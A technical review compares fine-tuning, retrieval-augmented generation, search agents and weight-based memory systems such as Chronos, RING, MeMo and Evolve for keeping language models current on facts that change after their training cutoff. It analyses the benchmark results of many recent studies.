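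Newer search agents also seem to depend partly on what they already know. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), 11 models with the same search tools scored lower on new questions than on older, fixed tests. The paper attributes the difference to the models relying less on parametric knowledge. Forbidding a model to answer from memory can therefore deprive it of useful knowledge even when it can search.

It helps if a model can tell when it doesn't need to search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which covers GPT-5.3-chat and two older OpenAI models, concludes that these models are quite good at this. Their answers were better when they chose not to search than when they did. Some of that difference may be because the prompts they answered without searching were easier.

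The LoRA model also lost some old knowledge, though much less than the RAG model appeared to. It answered 12 fewer historical questions and 43 fewer commonsense questions than the original model. Removing the retrieved text and the restrictive instruction would undo the RAG model's losses, but the LoRA model's losses would remain.

### The Chronos retriever

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Chronos, pays attention to dates and also gives the model a way to use what it knows. It first extracts the people or things a question mentions and the period it asks about. It then ranks the stored facts by a score that combines meaning and time:

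Score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × exp(−Δ/τ)

Similarity measures how close the embeddings of the search term and the fact are. Δ is the number of days between the fact's date and the period in question, and is zero for facts within that period. The researchers set α to 0.75 and τ to 180 days, so a fact dated 180 days outside the period gets a time score of 0.37.

Next, in a step called history reconstruction, Chronos prompts the model to list relevant dated facts about the period from memory. For the 2014 question, the model could add Gates. Chronos then puts all the facts on one timeline and prompts the model to identify what is missing. The model can supply another fact or request another search. For the question about Musk losing the top position, it added that Larry Ellison, who overtook Musk, was a cofounder of Oracle. Finally, the model answers using the timeline for the period and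 a separate history of each person or thing.

To find out which steps mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time, using GPT-4o.

| Version of Chronos | One date | Several dates | Several sources | Historical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.3% | 66.5% | 71.2% | 64.0% |
| Without the time score | 92.0% | 57.8% | 59.3% | 62.2% |
| Without history reconstruction | 97.7% | 67.4% | 72.9% | 6.3% |
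| Without the search for missing facts | 92.5% | 55.1% | 52.5% | 62.2% |
| Without the separate histories | 89.9% | 49.5% | 50.9% | 60.4% |

Chronos's improvement on the historical questions came from history reconstruction rather than time-aware search. Without history reconstruction, accuracy on these questions falls back to 6.3%, while removing the time score results in only two fewer correct answers out of 111. Chronos mostly recovers accuracy lost to the restrictive prompt, since GPT-4o answered 61.3% of these questions correctly without retrieval. The facts the model adds come from its memory, so they have no source and could be wrong.

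The time score helps more on questions that combine facts, where it adds 9 to 12 points. But it wrongly treats a fact from after the period the same as one from before it. On August 20, 2025, the world's richest person was Musk, who had regained the position 438 days earlier. That fact gets a time score of 0.09. Ellison took the position 21 days after August 20, and that fact gets 0.89. Chronos can still answer correctly, because it fetches several facts and sorts them by date. For facts that stay true until something changes, a better rule would favor the last change before the date in question.

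*Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) provides separate evidence for using dates. Every model tested did better when given the version of a Wikipedia article closest in time to the question than when given the latest version.

It is unclear how well Chronos would work outside this test. The same researchers designed the test and the system, and the store contained the facts they had used to write the questions, each on one line with an exact date. Web pages are longer, and many don't make clear when a statement was true. Chronos also has to run the model several times for each question.

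### Why the rankings differ

The two studies gave fine-tuning and retrieval quite different jobs.

| | Yang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Choose one of four options | Write the exact answer |
| Training data | Thousands of questions about the tested passages | Not stated |
| Facts to combine | Within one short passage | Often across dates or subjects |
| Retrieved text | Four long passages | Four one-line facts |
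| Changing answers | Not a focus | The main subject |

Most of these differences helped SFT in the first study and RAG in the second. Yang and colleagues trained their models to recognize the right option, which is easier than producing an exact name. Their RAG models had to find the relevant sentence in up to 4,000 tokens of text, which is hard for small models from 2023, while Liu and colleagues' RAG model only had to read four short statements.

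How widely a question's facts are spread probably matters most. Each of Yang and colleagues' questions drew all its facts from a single passage, and the model had trained on other questions about that passage. The closest match in the second study is the single-date test, where LoRA was only 9 points behind RAG even though it had to write its answers. LoRA's performance collapsed on questions that combined facts from different dates, and the first study had no questions of that kind.

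The studies therefore conflict less than their rankings suggest. Both are consistent with fine-tuning working well when the test questions resemble the training questions, and neither shows a fine-tuned model combining new facts it learned separately. An update loop could try to teach this skill by writing questions that span several documents, such as "How has Gridleaf's treatment of blanks changed since version 3?"

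The results of other comparisons also depend on whether the facts are new and whether they change. In *LiveSearchBench* (2025), retrieval improved accuracy much more on questions about facts from 2025 than on questions about facts from 2021, many of which the models could already answer without it. The synthetic training method of Han and colleagues outperformed RAG by an average of only 2.6% in relative terms, in tests based on stories, medical records and financial reports. Those tests did not require the model to replace an old answer and still give the period when it had been true.

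*EvoWiki* (2024) sorts facts into unchanged, changed and entirely new. It tested RAG and continued training on these facts and found signs that combining the two works better than using either alone. Neither of the 2026 studies tried a fine-tuned model with retrieval.

### Current models and search agents

No published study appears to compare a fine-tuned model with a current search agent on the same post-cutoff questions. The closest system to such an agent is Liu and colleagues' ReAct RAG, which they also ran with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, both released in 2024.

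| Model and method | One date | Several dates | Several sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 71.2% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ReAct RAG | 64.5% | 47.3% | 32.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, ReAct RAG | 91.6% | 59.6% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o, ReAct RAG | 93.4% | 56.4% | 45.8% |

With the small Llama model, LoRA beat repeated searching on single dates, and repeated searching also did worse than searching once, which scored 80.3%. The prompt allows the model to answer only when the retrieved facts explicitly contain the answer, and a weak model may use up its three steps without recognizing the answer in them. GPT-4o, however, gained almost 7 points from repeated searching. The benefit of a search agent evidently depends on the model that runs it, so results from small models may understate what current agents can do.

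Newer studies each cover only one of the two approaches. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tests systems including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which use search. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) uses facts that changed after February 16, 2026 to examine models that overlook evidence they have found. Neither study includes a fine-tuned model. *RING* (2026) instead trains a model to retrieve from its own weights, without a search engine.

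*AutoDataBench* compared seven leading models at writing training data for Talkie, and Kimi-3 did especially well. The test has no RAG condition, but it would be easy to add one. It trains Talkie by distillation from a teacher that has the supporting text in its prompt, so testing the teacher too would show how much accuracy the student loses by answering without the text.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new language model, compares adding search with using a larger model, not with fine-tuning. On short factual questions, a smaller model with search did substantially better than a larger one without it. The developers leave rare and recent facts to search, but they still want the model to learn many facts during training, because complex requests often require it to combine them and because knowledge of a subject improves its search queries.

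Any future comparison will also have to specify the search tool. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tests agents on recent news. It gives every model the same search system and normally allows up to five searches and five page visits per question. Its questions require several searches that build on one another, so these limits could affect whether a search agent beats a fine-tuned model.

Outsiders cannot fine-tune some of the strongest models, which makes the comparison even harder. They can compare a small fine-tuned model with a large search agent, a realistic choice for many developers, but the result would partly reflect the difference between the models. To isolate the effect of the method, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a recent open-weight model on a set of new documents and give another copy a search tool for the same documents. A third copy could have both the fine-tuning and the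 search tool.

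## Studies of search-equipped models that miss the answer

Enrique Lores became chief executive of PayPal on March 1, 2026. Five months later, *Retrieved but Not Read* asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss held the job. Luna searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an outdated article from the site.

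A search agent could get this fact wrong at several points:

- It doesn't search, and names Chriss from memory.
- It writes a poor query. Luna's contained "Alex Chriss CEO", which probably favored pages that describe him that way.
- The search engine returns no page about Lores.
- A page about Lores is in the results, but the agent doesn't open it.
- The agent reads that page and still answers "Chriss", the name it learned in its original training.
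- It relies on an outdated or false page instead of a correct one.
- It misreads the correct page, for example by confusing the date of the announcement with the date Lores started.

Agents' failure rates depend heavily on the questions and the setup. Accuracy on *LiveNewsBench* ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on the model, the agent software and the number of searches allowed.

### Models that do not search

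Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions about news from November 17 and 18, 2025, and 200 about common knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and only 1% of the common-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. For most of the rest, it chose "Not enough information to answer", although a search could have supplied the information.

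The wording of a question also affects how often models search. Some questions, such as "Who is PayPal's CEO?", contain no time hint like "2025" or "recent". GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast ran searches for only 77–82% of the news questions without such a hint, compared with 98–99% of those with one.

The comparison is a little unfair to Mistral Small. Its instructions were to search only for current information or obscure facts, and GPT-5 mini did not receive that instruction because of a software error. The models are also about a year old. Luna searched in all 1,747 of its runs on changed facts, although every prompt stated the date, which gave it an advantage.

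Searching every time is not a complete solution. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining to answer unanswerable ones.

### Answering without opening a page

*Retrieved but Not Read* covers 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, the latest cutoff any developer reported for the tested models. They include new warnings on drug labels, company revenues, deaths and athletes' transfers. Without search, Luna attempted 103 direct questions and answered 24 correctly (23.3%). With OpenAI's search tool, it answered 188 of 201 correctly (93.5%).

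The researchers also ran a controlled test in which Luna and six open-weight configurations (five models, one tested both with and without reasoning) received the same ten search results for each fact. The results always included a page with the right answer. The models could open pages or answer from the snippets, the short extracts that search engines show under each result. In a separate task, the models had to find the one outdated line in a list of otherwise true statements.

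| Model | Accuracy on direct questions | Runs with no page opened | Outdated line missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, OpenAI's search tool | 93.5% | 53.6% | Not reported |
| Luna | 91.8% | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 13.4% | 1.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 2.6% | 17.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 7.9% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.0% | 64.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 89.6% | 56.5% | 3.7% |
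| Qwen3-8B | 85.8% | 76.0% | 33.1% |

The accuracy figures leave out questions that a model declined to answer. They also make search look more reliable than it is for other tasks, such as checking a document for outdated information. gpt-oss-20b did best on direct questions but missed more than a fifth of the outdated lines, so a model that can answer "Who is PayPal's CEO?" may still overlook the wrong name in a document.

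Of the 112 outdated answers in the controlled runs, 87 came from runs in which the model opened no page. The rate of outdated answers was 6.4% when the model used only snippets and 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. For athletes' transfers, the rates were 20.2% and 2.1%. Snippets contained the new club for 72% of these transfers and the old club for 70%, so a model that read only snippets often had both names.

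This pattern alone doesn't show that skipping the page causes the errors, because Qwen3-8B, which opened the fewest pages, was also the weakest model on direct questions. In a separate experiment that provides better evidence, the researchers asked three models to check claims that named an athlete's former club, with no evidence, the search results, or the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. The table shows how often each model wrongly accepted the claims.

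| Model | No evidence | Search results | Page in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma failed 14 times with search, each time without opening a page. It made none of these mistakes when it was given the page, which is strong evidence that it could understand the page. Qwen3-8B accepted far more outdated claims with search than without. It may have rejected almost any claim when it had no evidence, and it may also have relied on outdated snippets when it searched. It still made eight mistakes when the right page was in its prompt.

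### When the old answer wins

An agent's prompt grows as it works, so by the time it answers, the question may be thousands of words back. The researchers tried repeating the full question after each page the model opened. This corrected 41 of 157 failed checks for outdated lines (26%). Repeating the question takes little extra computation, but the researchers reran only the failures, so some may have succeeded by chance, and the test could not show whether the repetition makes correct answers wrong.

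The researchers also examined how the old and new answers compete inside three open-weight models. One prompt stated that the footballer Anthony Gordon plays for Newcastle United, his former club. A second version added his current Wikipedia page, which lists Barcelona as his club. At each layer, the researchers converted the model's activations into scores for the two clubs.

At a late layer of Qwen3-8B, adding the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.6 and lowered Newcastle's by 6.0, and the model answered "Barcelona". On the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b still answered "Newcastle". Across all the players tested, when a model answered wrongly, the page usually still raised the new club's score, but it lowered the old club's score much less than when the model answered correctly. When Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, the new club typically ranked above the old one for several layers before the old one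 overtook it near the end.

The page therefore influenced the models even when they gave the old answer. But the old club was also in the prompt, so the experiment does not separate the effect of parametric knowledge from that of outdated text. The researchers observed the scores without changing the activations, so they did not establish what causes the failure.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that text in the prompt changed models' answers about facts that change often less easily than their answers about facts that never change. This suggests that facts that change often are especially hard to correct with retrieved text, which is a problem because people use retrieval largely for facts that change.

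The wording of a correction also affects whether a model uses it. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) describes a model that often repeated an outdated fact even when the correction was in the same prompt. The model was more likely to use the correction when the text named the question being answered. A notice that "Enrique Lores is PayPal's new CEO" should therefore work better than one saying only that Lores has joined the company.

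### Harder questions and misleading pages

The questions in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* usually require more reasoning. Its test, TREK, has 144 questions about fast-changing facts, drawn from three existing datasets. The researchers tested 13 models with and without search. The proprietary models mostly used their developers' search tools, while the open-weight models used Tavily. The table shows five of the models.

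| Model | Closed-book | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% |

Gemma 4 31B scored 92% on direct questions about single changed facts but only 17.4% on TREK, so success at looking up one new fact is weak evidence that a model can reason with several. However, TREK is not purely a test of post-cutoff knowledge. Only 21 of its questions concern 2026, and GPT-5.4, with an August 2025 cutoff, could answer almost half of the full set without searching.

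Scores depended heavily on the search tool. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's tool but 36.1–43.1% with three others, worse than without search. Qwen3.8-27B improved with all four tools and scored highest with Anthropic's, at 47.2%. A poor result from one search setup is therefore weak evidence against retrieval in general.

The researchers applied two tests to each error to find its cause. The first checks whether the search results contained the necessary evidence and, if not, whether the query or the search engine was at fault. The second reruns the model with only the pages that contain the evidence. If the model still answers incorrectly, it has misread those pages. If it answers correctly, the researchers add the other pages from its search, and a wrong answer then means that the added pages misled it.

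GPT-5.4 failed to use the evidence correctly in 88.9% of its errors and failed to find it in 27.8%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Each pair adds up to more than 100% because a model can fail in both ways on the same question. Most failures to use the evidence correctly came from misleading pages, though misreading became more common on harder questions.

These shares are based on few errors, 18 for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, judging by the reported percentages and significance tests. The researchers had excluded errors in which the reference answer was wrong, usually because the fact had changed again, so the accuracy scores probably understate how well the models did. TREK also counts a page as found if it appears in the search results, even if the model never opened it, so some of the errors it classifies as failures to use evidence may be the same failure that Luna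 made with PayPal.

A second experiment removed search and gave the models fixed sets of documents. One question concerned who has won the most Album of the Year awards, and the researchers added four kinds of misleading page:

- An outdated page says that Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea are tied with four wins.
- A near miss from 2026 says that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists, which answers a narrower question.
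- A republished page repeats the outdated claim with a 2026 date.
- A fabricated page says that John Hanes has six wins.

| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Right pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| With outdated pages and near misses | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| With all four kinds, sources shown | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| With all four kinds, sources hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

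Outdated pages did the least damage because a model can discard them by choosing the latest date. That method fails when a false or irrelevant page is newer, and the prompt made this worse by telling the models to use the documents' dates to find the most recent relevant answer. The false pages were artificial and had obviously suspicious site names, so the large drops show how vulnerable the models are to false pages but don't measure how often users would get wrong answers.

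The best remedy was having the model choose which documents to keep before answering. This raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% when it could see the sources and from 34.0% to 43.1% when it could not. The same step slightly reduced accuracy when the documents included no deliberately false pages.

### Which failures fine-tuning could remove

An update loop's research agent can make many of the same mistakes. The table shows what would probably happen if a loop tried to teach a model about Lores. These are inferences from how the systems work, since no study appears to have tested an update loop on a search agent's failures.

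| Failure when answering a question | Likely effect of the update loop |
|---|---|
| The model does not search | Removed, if the model learned the new fact |
| The query is poor or the right page is missing from the results | Removed only if the loop's own search found the page |
| The model does not open the page | Removed only if the loop's agent opened it |
| Older parametric knowledge overrules the page | Reduced, if training also weakened the old answer |
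| The model relies on an outdated or false page | Shared, if the loop's agent relied on it too |
| The model misreads the page | Shared, if the loop's agent misread it too |

The loop has time to open more pages and check them more carefully than an agent with a user waiting, because it researches a fact once for many future questions. Atreja instructs ALAS's research agent to look for several independent sources and to favor primary documentation. But in the PayPal case the outdated article was on the company's own site, so a preference for primary sources might not have helped. A mistake in the training data would affect every later question about the fact until someone corrected it, while a search agent might find the right page next time.

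Some evidence suggests that different models fail on the same facts. Prompts that led Luna to give an outdated answer with OpenAI's search tool also led to outdated answers in 12 of 93 controlled runs (13%), compared with 61 of 1,215 (5%) for other prompts. The research agent in a self-updating loop might therefore struggle with the same facts as search agents do.

A model that has learned a new fact may still answer with the old one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models on 8,746 changes of officeholder, such as a new CEO or head of state. When the question gave no date, the models preferred the older name in 4–10% of the cases where they could produce the newer one. Adding a date corrected 61–81% of these errors. The models had learned both names in their original training, so the study does not show how often the problem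 would remain after fine-tuning on the new name.

Fine-tuning did much worse in a small experiment. *Engram Injection* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) trained LoRA matrices on facts that changed and gave the model the current time with each question. The model had to answer correctly both before and after a change, and it failed on all 62 pairs of questions. The same 3-billion-parameter model got all 62 pairs right when it could retrieve four dated records. The method was experimental and training did not include the time gap used in the test, so ordinary fine-tuning on a single change of CEO could well do better.

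In *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of whether training helps a model accept retrieved text. They trained a separate set of small LoRA matrices on each passage from 300 news articles published in 2025. For each question, they loaded the matrices for the relevant passages and also put the passages in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.2% this way, compared with 69.8% with only the text and 20.3% with only the matrices. Some of the gain may have come from practice at answering questions, which the news test did not control for.

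In another test, the passages contradicted what the models had already learned. The models gave the passages' answers more often when they had both the text and the matrices, which suggests that training could help a new fact override an old one. But these passages were deliberately false, so training on an outdated article about Chriss would presumably strengthen that error in the same way. The experiment also loaded only the matrices relevant to each question, whereas an update loop like ALAS trains all its new facts into one model.

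## Tests with a whole news corpus stored in the model

*RING* (Retrieval-Internalized Generation), a study from August 2026, stores about 170,000 news articles in one set of weights instead of training separate LoRA matrices for each passage. The model itself has to find the right article, so it first writes out a news passage from memory and then answers the question from that passage.

The researchers tested this on News-2025, a collection of Chinese news articles from June and July 2025, which they also translated into English. GPT-5 wrote 10,000 test questions about the articles, which were published after Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, the models tested, were released. Before any training on the articles, Qwen3-8B answered only 6.8% of the English questions correctly, so almost all the facts were new to it. News-2025 is therefore a much cleaner test of updating than SQuAD or Wikipedia.

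### How RING stores and recalls a passage

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, a block of weights that processes each token separately and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. RING gives each layer two copies of this block. The "basic expert" keeps the original weights, while the "knowledge expert" is trained on the news. A small router in each layer sends each token to one of the two.

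The knowledge expert's output for a token is

E(h) = Σᵢ SiLU(gᵢ · h) (kᵢ · h) vᵢ

where h is the list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The sum runs over thousands of memory slots, each with a key kᵢ, a gate gᵢ and a value vᵢ. The key and gate determine how strongly a slot responds to h, and the value is what the slot then adds to the output. SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, so a gate can almost shut off its slot. RING trains the keys and values to store the articles. It then freezes them and trains the gates and the router to find what the model has stored, so learning to search cannot overwrite the news.

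The first of three training stages is continued pretraining on the articles, both in full and as 1.6 million three-sentence fragments with the article's title. Besides next-token prediction, RING trains the model to predict the first half or first quarter of a text while the rest is visible, so it practices working backward from later details to earlier ones. This raised the final accuracy from 33.5% to 35.1%.

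The second stage is supervised fine-tuning on 317,000 examples. A larger model wrote questions about the articles, and each target response contains the relevant fragment followed by the answer. For a question about Gridleaf's blank cells, the target would be the release note's lines about defaults, followed by the answer "missing". The researchers mixed in general math, coding and reasoning examples with no recalled fragment, so that the model learns to recall fragments only when a question requires it.

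The third stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for a correct answer, the right format and a recalled passage that matches the true one word for word. The researchers avoided a looser measure of similarity because it might reward passages that sound right but contain wrong facts. Accuracy was 28.4% without this stage, 32.2% when the reward ignored the recalled passage, and 35.1% with the full reward.

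The second and third stages left out the articles that the test questions were about, so the model learned those articles only as plain text. It learned how to use them from questions about other articles.

### Accuracy and delay

The table shows results on the English questions. Time to first token is the delay between a question and the first token of the response. In the version with reranking, the system finds ten articles, and a second model picks the best three.

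| Method | Accuracy, 8B | First token, 8B | Accuracy, 14B | First token, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.8% | 0.30 s | 7.3% | 0.57 s |
| LoRA | 21.4% | 0.34 s | 22.7% | 0.65 s |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.9% | 0.39 s | 28.8% | 0.60 s |
| RAG, one article | 33.8% | 1.81 s | 31.8% | 2.60 s |
| RAG, ten articles | 36.9% | 6.45 s | 35.9% | 7.62 s |
| RAG with reranking | 39.5% | 4.05 s | 38.3% | 4.85 s |
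| RING | 35.1% | 0.40 s | 41.2% | 0.78 s |

In English, RING with the 8B model did better than fine-tuning and slightly better than RAG with one article, but it trailed RAG with reranking by 4.4 points. In Chinese it trailed by 8.7 points. With the 14B model, RING led by 2.9 points in English and trailed by 1.9 in Chinese (37.9% to 39.8%). The paper's claim that RING matches or surpasses RAG is reasonable for the 14B model but too strong for the 8B model.

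RING scored about 6 points higher with the larger model, but all 12 RAG setups scored slightly lower with it, in both languages. This is odd, because a larger model from the same family should read supplied text at least as well. The paper doesn't explain the drop in RAG scores, which accounts for more than a point of RING's English lead.

### Why RAG stayed near 40%

A score of 40% is low for a system that can search the articles the questions are based on. The researchers do not report how often the search found the right article, or how well the models did with the right article in the prompt. Either number would help to determine whether the search or the models' reading of the articles was at fault.

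The results suggest that reading was part of the problem. The reranker chose its three articles from the ten that the search had found, yet the 8B model scored 2.7 points lower when given all ten than when given only those three. It evidently overlooked some answers when they came with seven extra articles.

Ambiguous questions may be another cause. GPT-5 wrote them from individual articles, and a question such as "How many people were injured in the fire?" could fit dozens of stories in a collection of this size, so no search system could reliably find the intended one. Translation errors are unlikely to matter much, because the best RAG score in Chinese was only 1.5 points higher than in English.

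As in the multiple-choice comparison, RAG was at a disadvantage because it used the original models, while RING had trained on more than 500,000 questions.

GPT-5.6 Luna scored far higher than 40% on direct questions about changed facts, so 40% is not a general limit on retrieval. However, it is a stronger model, and those questions were probably easier to search for.

### The fine-tuning baselines

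For full fine-tuning, the researchers continued pretraining the model on the raw articles, then trained it on a large set of question-answer pairs about them. They used the same data for LoRA. They do not report the number of pairs, the learning rates, the number of passes or the size of the LoRA matrices, so it is hard to judge how well they set up these baselines.

They also do not mention using varied synthetic text, so fine-tuning could probably do better than 26.9%. RING would probably benefit from such text too.

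One of the paper's tests also suggests that fine-tuning could do better. A version of RING without the separate experts scored 30.6%. If that version went through the same three training stages, as the paper implies, almost half of RING's 8-point lead over full fine-tuning came from better training, which could be applied to any open-weight model without changing its architecture.

### Whether the RAG delays are typical

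Time to first token favors RING because its first token belongs to the recalled passage, not to the answer. A model that generates 55 tokens per second would need 3.6 seconds to write the passage of about 200 tokens, which would erase RING's lead over RAG with reranking. The time until the answer begins would have been a better measure.

The RAG delays also look long. Each additional article added about half a second for the 8B model. The articles average about 2,000 tokens, and the model needs roughly 32 trillion calculations to process that many. The Nvidia H800 chips that the researchers used for training can do several hundred trillion per second, so a well-tuned system should need only about a tenth of a second per article. The paper does not describe the hardware or software used for the timings.

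The delay also depends on the embedding model. With one article, it ranged from 1.29 seconds with a small Qwen model to 3.95 seconds with OpenAI's. The small model was 3 points less accurate than the best one. RAG takes longer than answering from the weights, but the paper's figure of 3 to 19 times longer comes from this setup and is weak evidence about other setups.

### Adding the news in batches

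News arrives continuously, so the researchers also trained the models on successive batches, up to 100,000 articles in total. When each batch contained only new articles, the accuracy of full fine-tuning fell from about 27% to about 12%, while RING stayed above 30%. When training also replayed earlier data, full fine-tuning and another method, KBLaM, leveled off between 18% and 25%, and RING stayed above 33%.

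The researchers credit RING's separate weights for how little the model forgets. Keeping the weights separate explains why storing the news does not damage the original model or its search skill. But every batch of articles changes the same keys and values, so the separation doesn't fully explain why learning new articles did so little damage to the model's knowledge of older ones.

The researchers acknowledge that RING suits a fairly stable collection of documents. A search index can add or delete a document at any time, but RING needs more training to refresh its memory, so it suits fast-changing sources poorly. They did not test it on rapidly changing facts or on questions that require several searches. If RING had learned the documentation for Gridleaf 3 and then the version 4 release note, it might recall either one, and a developer could not simply delete the older text. The model may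 also distort a passage as it recalls it, so the passage is weaker evidence than a retrieved document.

### MeMo, a second model used as memory

RING changes the model that answers the user, which is impossible when the developer keeps the weights private. *MEMO* (Quek, Lee et al., 2026) avoids this problem by training a separate, smaller model on the new documents. The main model stays unchanged and sends the memory model questions in ordinary text. The researchers could therefore use the same memory model with Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, and with Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

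To train the memory, another language model turns the documents into between 660,000 and 1.6 million question-answer pairs. It extracts facts, combines related ones, and rewrites questions that make no sense without the source. To counter the reversal curse, it also writes questions that describe a person or thing and ask for the name. Finally, it writes questions that connect several documents.

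When a user asks a question, the main model breaks it into simple parts and sends them to the memory. It then tries to identify the person or thing the question is about, queries the memory for more details and writes the answer. The last two steps can take up to 15 rounds. For a question about Gridleaf, the model might first query the memory for the current version and then for how that version handles blank cells.

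The table compares MeMo with HippoRAG2, a RAG system that links passages in a network. The BrowseComp-Plus benchmark has hard research questions, NarrativeQA has questions about books and movie scripts, and MuSiQue has questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia.

| Main model and source of facts | BrowseComp-Plus | NarrativeQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HippoRAG2 | 56.1% | 21.4% | 42.2% |
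| Qwen2.5-32B, MeMo | 54.2% | 26.9% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no documents | 1.3% | 26.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HippoRAG2 | 66.3% | 23.2% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MeMo | 66.7% | 53.6% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, right documents in prompt | 88.3% | 60.4% | 73.0% |

MeMo's largest advantage over RAG is on NarrativeQA with Gemini, but retrieval performed poorly there. HippoRAG2 scored lower than Gemini did with no documents, and the best RAG system only matched the no-document score of 26.6%. The test covered ten books and scripts, each short enough to fit in Gemini's prompt.

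One of MeMo's advantages over RAG was that the main model could question the memory many times, while the RAG systems seem to have searched only once. When the researchers limited Qwen to one round of questions, MeMo scored 32.6% on BrowseComp-Plus and 37.6% on MuSiQue, both below HippoRAG2. It would be better to compare MeMo with a search agent that is allowed the same number of rounds.

MeMo's second advantage is more serious. The researchers grouped the documents in BrowseComp-Plus and MuSiQue by test question to write the questions that connect documents. MeMo's training data could therefore link the documents that a test question required, mixed with some irrelevant ones. The RAG systems had to find those links themselves. Without this step, a smaller version of MeMo fell from 42.9% to 24.2% on MuSiQue, although removing it also cut the training data by four-fifths. A developer who didn't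 know the users' questions in advance would need another way to group the documents.

Irrelevant documents lowered MeMo's scores less than HippoRAG2's. When the researchers added one irrelevant document for every relevant one, HippoRAG2 lost 5 to 6 points, while MeMo lost less than 2 on MuSiQue and nothing on BrowseComp-Plus.

Updating the memory is harder. Quek and colleagues trained separate memories on two halves of NarrativeQA and merged their weights, which avoids retraining on everything when new documents arrive. Accuracy fell from 26.9% to 15.8% with Qwen and from 53.6% to 34.5% with Gemini. They write that the merged memory still beat every RAG system, but with Qwen, two RAG systems scored higher, at more than 20%.

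A smaller memory can adjust the main model's predictions directly. Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, trained one by distillation from a copy of the main model that had retrieved passages in its prompt. At each step, the system adds the memory's correction to the main model's score for every possible next token:

final score = original score + γ × correction

where γ sets the strength of the correction. On five sets of questions, the average overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers rose only from 32.8% to 34.5%. The memory corrected 704 of 38,627 answers and spoiled 381. RAG with a simple keyword search averaged about 29.5%, less than the model without documents, so it was a weak rival. The memory's training text was a 2021 copy of Wikipedia, so this was not a test of recent facts either.

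### Evolve, a store of written articles

Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* that retrieved text is easy to revise but adds delay. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) proposes combining text and weights, with trained memories for stable knowledge and a small written store for facts that change.

*Evolve* (Hovagimian, 2026) stores all added knowledge as text. It pairs a small model, Qwen 3.5 2B, with a growing collection of short encyclopedia-style articles. When a question arrives, the system looks for a relevant article. If it finds none, a much larger "teacher" model writes one, which stays in the collection for later questions. The small model then answers from the article.

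The teacher gives each article an expiry time, which might be minutes away for a price or a year for a stable fact. If a question calls up an expired article, the teacher rewrites it first. The system also periodically merges overlapping articles. Merging them shrank the store by about a third with little effect on accuracy.

The table shows results on 250 questions from each of three sets, starting with an empty store.

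| Questions | Small model alone | With Evolve | Found in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovagimian's own | 33.0% | 84.0% | 14.0% |
| Natural Questions | 20.4% | 60.2% | 0.0% |
| TriviaQA | 30.4% | 82.4% | 0.0% |

These gains are large, but they are mostly due to the teacher. The study does not report how well the teacher would have answered the questions itself. In 36 cases in the first set, the small model gave a wrong answer even though the article contained the right one. For example, it gave the ratio 2:1 as 1:2.

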